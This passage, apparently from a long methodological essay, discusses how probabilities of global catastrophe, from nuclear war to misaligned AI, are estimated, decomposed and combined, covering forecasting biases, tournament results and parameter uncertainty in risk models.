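Baum and colleagues give no overall probability, because they think any figure would involve a lot of guesswork. Instead, they compiled 60 historical incidents that could help others estimate the inputs. They do report numbers from Martin Hellman's earlier model of a single route, in which a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 leads to war between Russia and the United States. In the model, initiating events occur at a rate of 0.06 per year, and a third of them become full crises. Hellman had no record from which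 to estimate the last two steps, the use of a nuclear weapon and escalation to full-scale war, so he gave each a probability of 0.1 to 0.5. Multiplying these numbers gives 0.02% to 0.5% per year, or 2% to 39% over a century at a constant rate. Any other routes would add to this. Baum and colleagues point out that even the rate of 0.06 is uncertain, because it is based on only three events.

Some of the 14 scenarios overlap. The Cuban missile crisis might have led to an intentional strike, but it also included false alarms, one of them caused by a satellite that looked like a missile heading for Florida. The model lists such an episode under several scenarios. This makes sense in a list of ways a war might have begun, but a probability estimate has to count a single war only once.

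International tension is also a common cause of all four inputs. Baum and colleagues expect provocations and some kinds of false alarm to be more frequent in tense periods, and leaders to be more likely to act on them. Filling in the formula with averages can therefore understate the risk. Suppose nine years in ten are calm, with 0.1 provocations per year and a 0.1% chance that each leads to war, and the tenth is tense, with one provocation and a 5% chance that it leads to war. The true average rate of war is 0.51% per year. Multiplying the average number of provocations per year (0.19) by the average of the yearly chances (0.59%) gives only 0.11%. The correct conditional probability is the average over provocations, not over years, and more than half of the provocations come in the tense years.

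### Ord's total for the century

The philosopher Toby Ord combined a wider range of dangers in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
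| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord's overall figure is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Adding his estimates for the individual dangers gives 19%, and combining them as if they were independent gives 18%. The difference matters little because Ord offers the numbers only as a guide to the right order of magnitude. Adding would be exact if each estimate were the chance that a given danger is the one that destroys humanity's future, because only one can do so. If each is instead the chance that the danger would do so if nothing else did first, the possibilities overlap and the sum is slightly too high.

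Ord also discusses *risk factors*, conditions that make several existential risks worse. His main example is war between great powers. It could increase the danger from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI, so much of its effect is already in the table. Adding a separate line for it would count the same catastrophes twice.

Overlap between risks also means that removing one lowers the total by less than the size of that risk. Independent risks of 10% and 90% give a total of 91%. Removing the smaller one lowers the total by one percentage point, and removing the larger lowers it by 81. The effect is small for risks the size of Ord's. A 10% risk and a 3.3% risk give a total of 13%, and removing either lowers the total by nearly the full size of that risk.

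### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

In a *conjunctive* model of risk, disaster requires several conditions together, while in a *disjunctive* model any one of several is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Carlsmith's six premises as an example of the first and an argument by Nate Soares as an example of the second. According to the page, both models are simplifications, since a real disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is.

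A rule of logic called De Morgan's law turns one kind of model into the other:

not (A or B) = (not A) and (not B)

not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

If any one of five routes would cause a catastrophe, survival requires avoiding all five, as Critch and Tsimerman say of their own categories. The same argument is therefore disjunctive about catastrophe and conjunctive about survival. These labels describe how someone has arranged the possibilities, and a disjunctive risk can still be unlikely. For example, a hundred routes with a one-in-a-million chance each have a combined probability of only 0.01%.

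Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at over 90%. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI with human-level ability across most kinds of mental work. Soares thinks we survive only in a narrow range of outcomes, which require three kinds of success. The world must be in a state where somebody can use AGI to prevent disaster, researchers must solve the technical problem of making it safe, and the organisations that build it first must behave well. Each has further requirements. For example, a leading organisation needs enough time, and its managers must be able to tell a real safety solution from a fake one.

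Such a list can exaggerate risk in the same way that the multiple-stage fallacy can understate it. Suppose survival has ten requirements, each with a true conditional probability of 97%. The chance of ruin is then 26%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each requirement 90% will estimate it at 65%.

Soares raises the objection and accepts part of it. He says the requirements are correlated, because a civilisation that can solve one problem is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. However many problems he lists, the chance of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every requirement, and that otherwise it has a 20% chance of meeting each one. The overall chance of meeting any one requirement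 is then 28%. For three requirements, multiplying these chances gives a 2.2% chance of survival, but the true figure is 10.7%. For ten, the product is about 1 in 340,000, while the true figure is still 10%.

Given this concession, Soares's figure of over 90% depends mainly on his low opinion of how competently people will respond, for which he cites the US government's handling of COVID-19. The length of the list adds little, so if someone thinks institutions would respond much better to a visible threat from AI, the number of ways to fail gives them no reason to accept the figure. Soares also says that some requirements can substitute for others, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

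A commenter on the essay, titotal, pointed out that it left out the premise that an early AI system acting against human interests would succeed in defeating humanity. Without that premise, failing to make AI safe is only the first step on a route to catastrophe. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the essay, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. His evidence included AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook centuries of human skill at the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself. Even if that is a good reason to give the step a high probability, the step still belongs in the calculation. If its probability were 80%, for instance, the risk from such systems could be no higher than 80%, even if every other step were certain.

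### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, arrange the possibilities the other way round. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI, any one of which would be enough:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
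- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy humanity.

Destruction requires all four to fail, so its probability is a product of four failures, each conditional on the earlier ones. The period is a few thousand years, and "destruction" includes near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy. The results are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the total for several imaginary forecasters:

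| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on the chance of each way of surviving, and by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist is too confident, because each way of surviving faces serious difficulties. For example, a ban would have to hold worldwide for thousands of years, and small failures of oversight would accumulate over the same period. They conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus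 a combined chance of 80% must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75% to get the risk below 5%.

If each of Soares's three kinds of success had a 50% chance, ruin would be 87.5% likely, compared with the moderate optimist's 6.25% here. The two arguments differ on whether humanity needs everything to go right or only one thing, and rewording them can't settle that.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the four ways to survive are linked. Much oversight of powerful AI would probably use other AI systems, which would have to be aligned. If half the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI, oversight has a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, instead of 50%, and the moderate optimist's estimate rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight that relies on a ban. If the three kinds have equal shares, only a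 third of the original 50% remains once alignment and the ban have failed, and the estimate rises to 10.4%.

All these calculations use the same formula. Cappelen and colleagues asked for the chance of oversight after everything else has failed, so a careful forecaster would have allowed for the link. Grossi's example shows how easy it is to write 50% without doing so. It also shows that equal shares are a poor substitute for evidence, since his answer moved from 9.4% to 10.4% when he divided oversight into three kinds instead of two.

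A similar problem affects Grossi's argument about ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one layer for all of these, with a 50% chance of success, halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. Grossi then supposes that the layer contains four separate ways to survive and gives each a 50% chance of failing, which lowers the risk to 0.39%. But if the whole layer has a 50% chance of failing, the four chances of failure, each assuming the earlier ways have failed, must multiply to 50%. They would be about 84% each if they are equal, and the risk would stay at 3.1%. Discovering four promising ways to survive could be a good reason to raise the layer's chance of success, but that change would come from new evidence rather than from splitting the layer. Grossi is right that nothing in the model determines the original 50%.

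His example of a failed ban is harder to fit into the model. A frightened public might cut off money for AI research without stopping powerful AI from arriving later, and the methods of oversight would then be out of date. "The ban failed" covers both this future and one in which nobody tried a ban, so the chance that oversight works has to be a weighted average of its chances in the two futures. If oversight has a 30% chance of working after a failed attempt and a 60% chance when nobody tried, and the two futures are equally likely, the average is 45%. That average is enough to calculate the total risk, but a government deciding whether to attempt a ban needs the two separate figures.

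## Do people judge the total differently when it is split into parts?

Listing routes C1 to C20 separately or as one line makes no difference to the total if the twenty probabilities add up to the one they replace. But in most catastrophe estimates, people estimate the probabilities by judgement, and their numbers depend partly on the list they use, as Grossi's did when he divided the unknown ways to survive AI into four. Psychologists have run experiments on similar effects since the 1970s.

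### Removing branches from a fault tree

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked college students why a car might fail to start. One group saw a fault tree with six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named causes removed. Everyone had to divide 100 starting failures among the branches in their tree, and the instructions warned that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility.

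The "other" branch should have taken over the share of whatever was missing. On the full tree, the students gave "other" 7.8%, and they gave the starting system, the ignition and mischief 39% between them. Students who did not see those three causes should therefore have put "other" at about 46.8%, but their average was 14%. The experimenters also tested professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report these results:

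| Group | Causes missing from the tree | "Other" if they had fully adjusted | "Other" in their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree, although the groups of mechanics were very small. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but the difference in these figures is slightly larger than that suggests. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

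People gave most of the removed causes' probability to the causes still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that a starting failure of any kind was less likely. This result is more worrying for catastrophe estimates, because people in the first task only divided a fixed total of 100. An analyst who names three routes to disaster and adds a line for "other" may give that line too little probability, making the total too low.

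Fischhoff and colleagues also found an effect in the opposite direction. When they showed one branch as two, people thought it was more important.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description A has some *support*, s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence for it that a person can bring to mind. The judged probability that A is true, rather than an alternative B, is A's share of the support:

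P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Suppose a general description A covers exactly the same cases as "A₁ or A₂", as "death from natural causes" covers the same cases as "death from disease or from some other natural cause". The theory then assumes that:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts of an event, which Tversky and Koehler call *unpacking*, can therefore increase its support, and judging each part separately can increase it further. People may have forgotten some parts, and even the parts they remembered may seem more likely once mentioned.

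In an invented example, a forecaster's support is 1 for "a global catastrophe this century" and 9 for "no global catastrophe", which gives catastrophe a probability of 1/10, or 10%. Rewording the question can change this answer even if the forecaster learns nothing new about the world. If the question lists nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other causes, the support for catastrophe might rise to 1.6, and its probability to 1.6/10.6, or about 15%. If the question instead describes several ways the century could go well, and this raises the support for "no global catastrophe" to 12, the probability of catastrophe falls to 1/13, or about 8%.

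In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students judged the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. On average they gave "natural causes" 58%. Separate judgements of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes averaged 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the students gave the whole category 32%, but their judgements of its parts added up to 53%.

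Splitting natural causes into parts made the estimate of their share more accurate, but splitting unnatural causes made that estimate less accurate. American figures from the 1970s, which Slovic and colleagues reproduce, imply that disease caused about 92% of all deaths from disease, accidents, homicide and suicide, and unnatural causes about 8%. A more detailed list may raise an estimate because it helps people remember real dangers, or only because they pay more attention to the dangers listed, and the experiment gives no general way to tell which.

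In these studies, the probabilities people gave for two opposite possibilities usually added up to about 100%. With three or more possibilities, the probabilities they gave for the parts tended to add up to more than the probability they gave for the whole, which psychologists call *subadditivity*. This effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies, such as the number of deaths out of all deaths, than when they estimated probabilities. Checking that a forecaster's probabilities for "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" add up to 100% is therefore a poor test of consistency, because most people would pass it.

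### The pull towards equal shares

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen describe a related bias, *partition dependence*, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. They suggest that people start by giving each of the n branches on a list the same probability, 1/n, and then adjust too little for what they know. Their estimates would therefore depend on how the analyst divided up the possibilities.

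The wording of a question can suggest a partition without listing one. In 2003, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich compared asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week with asking how likely the hottest day of next week is to be a Sunday. Both questions are about the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities and a starting point of 1/2, while the second suggests seven and a starting point of 1/7. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of that work, supports partition dependence but finds that it depends more on context than expected. Asking for a range instead of a single number may not prevent the bias. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained people still showed it when they gave lower and upper probabilities.

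A simple model shows how large the effect could be. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judgement as a linear combination of a person's support for an event and a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. In a simple version, with a weight w on equal shares:

judged probability = (1 − w) × what the person's evidence supports + w × 1/n

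Suppose w is 0.1 and a forecaster's evidence supports the probabilities in the invented example, in which the total was 6% and the C routes together had 1%. The forecaster's answers then depend on the list:

| Branches on the list | Number | Judged total for catastrophe | Judged total for the C routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; four kinds of safe future | 5 | 7.4% | |
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 2 | 10.4% | |
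| A; B; all C routes; no catastrophe | 4 | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| A; B; C1 to C20 separately; no catastrophe | 23 | 15.0% | 9.6% |

The total doubles between the top row and the bottom one. The C routes matter even more for the expected loss, because each would kill 8 billion people. A small pull towards equal shares would raise their expected deaths from 80 million to about 270 million if they were listed on one line, and to about 770 million if they were listed on twenty. The weight of 0.1 is only an illustration, and someone with good evidence about each branch might show a much weaker effect. But this pull is especially likely to inflate small probabilities, because an equal share of even a long list is usually far larger than 0.05%.

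### Chains and alternatives judged as a whole

People also make mistakes when they judge a compound event without splitting it. Maya Bar-Hillel tested this in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973) by offering people bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag and putting each marble back before the next draw. The bets had nearly equal chances of winning:

- Drawing one red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red has a 50% chance.
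- Drawing red seven times in a row, when 90% of the marbles are red, has a 48% chance (0.9⁷).
- Drawing red at least once in seven tries, when 10% of the marbles are red, has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷).

Most people preferred the run of seven to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet on at least one red marble in seven tries. Both times, they chose the bet with the lower chance of winning. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed the pattern to *anchoring*, in which people start from the probability of one draw (90% or 10%) and adjust too little. People overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several routes will.

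Bar-Hillel's result is compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy. People can overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge a plausible story as a whole, and underestimate it when they multiply overly cautious figures for the steps. Her participants knew the probabilities of the individual draws and only had to combine them, whereas a forecaster of nuclear war has to estimate the probabilities too. Her result is still a reason to distrust an overall impression of a long chain, even when the product of its steps also looks suspect.

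When an outcome can happen by separate routes, both the marble experiment and support theory imply that people's judgement of the whole will tend to be lower than the total implied by their judgements of the parts. The total calculated from the parts was correct by design in the marble experiment, so the error was in the judgement of the whole. When people judged causes of death, the parts were judgements too, and their total could be the worse of the two estimates.

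### Totals and causes in a forecasting tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, participants gave probabilities for both the total risk and separate causes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the initial results. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records in short-term forecasting. They discussed their reasons for four months, but neither group changed the other's views much.

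*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median expert put it at 6%. "Extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. For a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 9% for superforecasters and 20% for experts. A post by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for each cause.

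| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.004% |
| Sum of these medians | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Median for the total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The median estimates for the individual causes add up to almost nine-tenths of the median total for catastrophe, but less than half of the one for extinction. These gaps may not reflect incoherent judgement, because medians need not add up even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent. They also run in the opposite direction from the gap in support theory, since here the whole is larger than the sum of its parts.

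Consider three imaginary forecasters who each worry about a different cause:

| | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 5.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.2% |

Each forecaster's total equals the sum of their own figures, but the medians for the causes add up to only 0.3%. Medians can also add up to more than the total. If three forecasters each gave zero to a different one of the three causes and 2% to the other two, the median for every cause would be 2%. The medians would add up to 6%, while every forecaster's total would be 4%. Arithmetic means do add up when the same forecasters answer every question consistently, though a few extreme answers can dominate a mean.

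This explanation probably doesn't fully account for the gap in the tournament. Forecasters who were more worried about one cause also tended to be more worried about the others. If everyone ranked in the same order on every cause, the same person would be in the middle each time, and the medians would add up exactly. The gap could instead come from causes that the table leaves out, because the question about total risk covered every cause of extinction, including those that nobody had thought of. The figures for pathogens also came from a separate survey after the tournament, and the number of people who answered varied between questions. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counts 157 forecasts for total extinction and 163 for extinction from AI.

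The experts' medians are even harder to add because they come from different groups of people. AI specialists had a median of 3% for extinction from AI, and biosecurity specialists had a median of 1% for extinction from engineered pathogens. To check whether participants' estimates were coherent, an analyst would have to compare each person's total with that person's own figures for the causes.

### Percentages, odds and other formats

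The institute also surveyed the public, and changing the form of the question affected those estimates far more than any of the changes above. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5%. When they answered in odds, and were shown the odds of rare events such as an asteroid strike for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000 lower.

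Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because these are among the smallest numbers people normally use on a percentage scale. But 5%, or 1 in 20, looks enormous next to odds of 1 in 300,000. The comparisons and the format changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. The size of the drop does suggest that many respondents had no firm probability in mind, so it would be a mistake to treat the lower figure as their real opinion.

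An older experiment found large differences without such comparisons. Four groups estimated how deadly various conditions were, and Slovic and colleagues give the averages (geometric means), which the experimenters had converted to deaths per 100,000 people affected:

| Question | Influenza | Diabetes | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of 100,000 people affected, how many die? | 393 | 487 | 13,011 |
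| Given the number affected, how many died? | 6 | 101 | 3,666 |
| For each person who died, how many survived? | 26 | 52 | 131 |
| Given the number who died, how many survived? | 511 | 5,666 | 27,477 |
| Actual rate | 1 | 800 | 16,250 |

For heart attacks, the highest answer was about 210 times the lowest. No format was best for every condition. Answers to the question about deaths per 100,000 were fairly close for diabetes and heart attacks but almost 400 times too high for influenza. A forecaster who switches formats halfway through a calculation could therefore get a very different total without changing any of the routes.

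### Does splitting improve accuracy?

These biases would not matter much if estimates from parts were more accurate than direct guesses. The best evidence comes from studies in which people estimate quantities that the experimenter can look up. Donald MacGregor reviewed this work in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001) and recommended splitting a problem only when the answer is very uncertain. He and Scott Armstrong published an experiment in 1994 in which 280 people worked on ten problems. Splitting helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but often made estimates of more ordinary ones less accurate.

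The probability of a global catastrophe is both extreme and uncertain, which is a reason to split the estimate into parts. But most of the quantities in these studies were large numbers that people could work out from familiar parts, such as a population and an average rate of use. The steps towards a disaster that has never happened may be no easier to judge than the disaster itself.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) studied the question mathematically in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*. They treat each judgement as a true value plus a random error and ask when combining several judgements gives a smaller error than one direct judgement. Suppose the world could be in any of k conditions with known probabilities w₁ to wₖ, and a forecaster judges the risk under each condition. If every judgement has an independent error with a standard deviation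 of σ, the error in the combined total is:

σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

With four equally likely conditions and an independent error of 10 percentage points in each judgement, the total has an error of 5 points. If one condition has a probability of 85% and the other three have 5% each, the error is 8.5 points, because the total depends mostly on one judgement. Errors also cancel less if they have a common source. With a correlation of 0.5, the four equally likely conditions give an error of about 8 points.

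Splitting helps less when the parts are steps to be multiplied, because their proportional errors accumulate. If each of three steps is typically wrong by a factor of 1.3 and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If all three errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 2.2. The chain is still worth using if a direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 5. However, the bias towards giving each part an equal share is systematic, and adding more parts can make it worse.

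### Reconciling the whole with the parts

Direct judgements of a total and judgements of its parts go wrong in different ways, so a forecaster can use each to check the other. The forecaster can, for example, write down the total before seeing any list of causes, estimate the parts on another occasion, and look for the reason if the results disagree. Automatically trusting the more detailed estimate would lose the benefit of comparing them.

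In the tournament's follow-up survey, the 78 superforecasters who responded gave a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Their median rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. A forecaster who held both views could give AGI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by then, because 22.5% of 1% is already the full 0.225%. Anyone who thinks it is more likely than that has to change at least one of the other two numbers. The calculation cannot show that the group was inconsistent, because these are medians and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently.

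A computer can also make the adjustment. Joel Predd and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, look for the set of coherent probabilities closest to what people said, as measured by the sum of squared changes. Suppose a forecaster gives three mutually exclusive routes 3%, 2% and 2%, but puts the total at 5% instead of 7%. The nearest coherent answer lowers each route by half a percentage point and raises the total by the same amount, giving 2.5%, 1.5%, 1.5% and a total of 5.5%.

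Whatever happens, this change improves the forecaster's *Brier score*, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes (1 if an event occurs, 0 if not), so lower is better. The score falls from 0.0042 to 0.0041 if there is no catastrophe, and by the same 0.0001 if one of the routes occurs. This improvement is tiny, and it does not mean that 5.5% is closer to the true risk than 5% was. Squared changes are also a poor measure for very small routes. If the forecaster had listed a fourth route at 0.05%, the adjustment would have reduced it to zero, which could remove most of the expected loss if that route was the one that would kill everybody.

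Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) ran similar checks on language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and measured how much money somebody could make by betting against the contradictions. Models with more consistent answers also tended to make more accurate forecasts. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of accuracy on questions that won't be answered for decades, though a model could give consistent answers that are all too high.

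Consistency checks can miss the bias that Fischhoff and colleagues found. Every student who saw a shortened fault tree had to give numbers that added up to 100, so each set of answers was coherent. The bias showed up only in comparison with another group, which had seen a different tree. A forecaster working alone can get some of the same protection by estimating the risk again with a different partition, such as place of origin instead of cause, and comparing the two totals.

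## What happens when the probabilities are themselves uncertain?

Even after checking an estimate against different lists and question formats, a forecaster may not know whether the chance of a disaster is nearer 0.1% or 20%. This uncertainty about the right value of a probability in a model is called *parameter uncertainty*. An expected-loss calculation needs a single probability for each branch. The forecaster could use the most likely value, the median (which the true value is equally likely to be above or below) or the mean, and these can be far apart.

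### Why a single decision needs the mean

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the probability of some catastrophe is 0.1%, a 30% chance that it is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The most likely value and the median are both 0.1%. The mean is much higher:

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.36%

Imagine 10,000 situations that all look the same to this forecaster. In 6,000 of them the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, so about 6 end in catastrophe. In another 3,000 the probability is 1%, which adds about 30, and in the last 1,000 it is 20%, which adds about 200. The total is about 236 in 10,000, so someone who has to act now, without knowing which kind of situation this is, faces a 2.36% chance of catastrophe.

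If the catastrophe would kill 1 billion people, the expected loss is 23.6 million deaths. Using the median would give 1 million, because it leaves out the 20% case, which accounts for 200 of the 236 catastrophes. A forecaster who was certain that the probability was 2.36% would get the same expected loss, so the spread of possible values doesn't affect this calculation, though it does matter to somebody who could investigate before acting. If the number of deaths also differs between the three cases, the forecaster has to multiply each case's probability by its number of deaths before averaging.

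### Multiplying uncertain probabilities

Means are harder to use in a chain, because the mean of a product is not always the product of the means. For two uncertain probabilities X and Y, with E standing for the mean:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The last term is the *covariance*, which is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Multiplying the means gives the right answer only when the covariance is zero.

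In a longer chain, each factor has to be uncorrelated with the product of all the factors before it. Checking the factors in pairs is not enough. Suppose three probabilities are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, and the third is 0.3 exactly when the first two are equal. No two of them are correlated, but the mean of the product is 0.9%, while the product of the means is 0.8%. Multiplying the means always gives the right answer if the uncertainties are fully independent, meaning that learning the true values of some factors would not change the forecaster's beliefs about the others.

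A standard case from reactor safety shows how large the error can be. Suppose an accident requires two identical valves to fail. The probability that a valve fails when needed is either 0.001 or 0.1, with equal chance, and it is the same for both valves. Once we know this rate, the two failures are independent. The mean rate is 0.0505, and squaring it gives 0.26%. But the rate is either low for both valves or high for both, so the correct figure is:

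½ × 0.001² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.50%

The squared mean is too low by almost half. *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis* (Deng, 2018) gives the general formula for two components with the same unknown rate: E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X), where the variance Var(X) measures how spread out the possible rates are. With three valves, the cubed mean is 0.013%, but the correct figure is 0.050%, nearly four times as high.

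As in the example of the fragile and robust worlds, the first failure is evidence about the shared condition. It raises the second valve's chance of failing from 5.05% to about 9.9%.

### State-of-knowledge correlation

George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan warned about this error in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). Nuclear engineers call the effect *state-of-knowledge correlation* because it comes from what the analyst knows about the components. It can occur even if one component's failure doesn't cause another's.

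Analysts usually estimate the failure rate of one pump from experience with all similar pumps, according to *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry. If that estimate is too low, it is too low for every pump in the plant. Analysts can allow for this in a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer runs the calculation many times, each time with random values for the uncertain inputs. In each run, the computer should draw one failure rate and use it for the whole group of pumps, because drawing a separate rate for each pump makes the mean too low and the range of results too narrow.

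The effect grows quickly with the uncertainty. Engineers often describe an uncertain failure rate by a *range factor*, the ratio of its 95th percentile to its median. For a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve common in this work, the error from multiplying means is:

| Range factor | Components that must all fail | Correct mean compared with the product of means | Share of total risk at which the error in the total reaches about 10% |
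|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.6 times | 18% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.8 times | 3% |
| 10 | 2 | 7 times | 2% |
| 10 | 3 | 360 times | Much less than 1% |

The last column contains EPRI's rules of thumb. For example, when the range factor is 3, an analyst can ignore the correlation between two components if the accidents that happen only when both fail make up less than 18% of the plant's total risk.

Such errors often matter little in the total for a whole reactor. In several sample models that EPRI examined, the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) gives two reasons. Many kinds of failure contribute to the total, so the correlated ones usually make up a small share of it. Data from the plant also let analysts estimate separate rates for components that would otherwise share one. EPRI adds that models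 already include physical common causes that make similar components fail together, and these often contribute more to the total than the correlation does.

But EPRI notes that the effect can be large in accidents where several valves rupture at the same time. Choi warns that an analyst who ignores the correlation may also underestimate the probability of a combination of failures so badly that it falls below the cut-off and drops out of the calculation.

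The reasons for ignoring the correlation in a reactor study apply poorly to estimates of global catastrophe. Such estimates often consist of a few long chains of steps instead of hundreds of different contributors, and the same person may judge every step using the same general beliefs about technology or government. They also lack an equivalent to data from the plant.

### Uncertain risks over time

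Like any common cause, an unknown shared failure rate raises the chance that every part fails and lowers the chance that at least one does. If the failure of either of the two valves were enough to cause an accident, the probability of an accident would be 9.6%, compared with 9.8% if the two uncertain rates were treated as unrelated.

The difference can be much larger for a danger that returns every year. If the risk is certainly 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is:

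1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Now suppose the yearly risk has an even chance of being 0% or 2%, and stays the same throughout the century. The mean is still 1% for the first year, but the chance over the century is lower:

½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) = 43%

Over any period, however long, this chance can never exceed 50%, because half the time there is no danger at all. Each year without a catastrophe is also evidence that the risk is zero:

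| Years survived | Chance that the risk is 2% a year | Mean risk for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 50 | 27% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.23% |

The mean is still the right figure for a decision about the century, but the forecaster has to work out the century's probability for each possible yearly rate and then average the results, because averaging the rates first gives the wrong answer. Deng cites *Jensen's inequality* as the mathematical rule behind both effects. When a graph curves upwards, as the square of a probability does, the average of the results is at least as high as the result for the average input. The chance of at least one catastrophe curves the other way, so uncertainty about the yearly rate lowers it.

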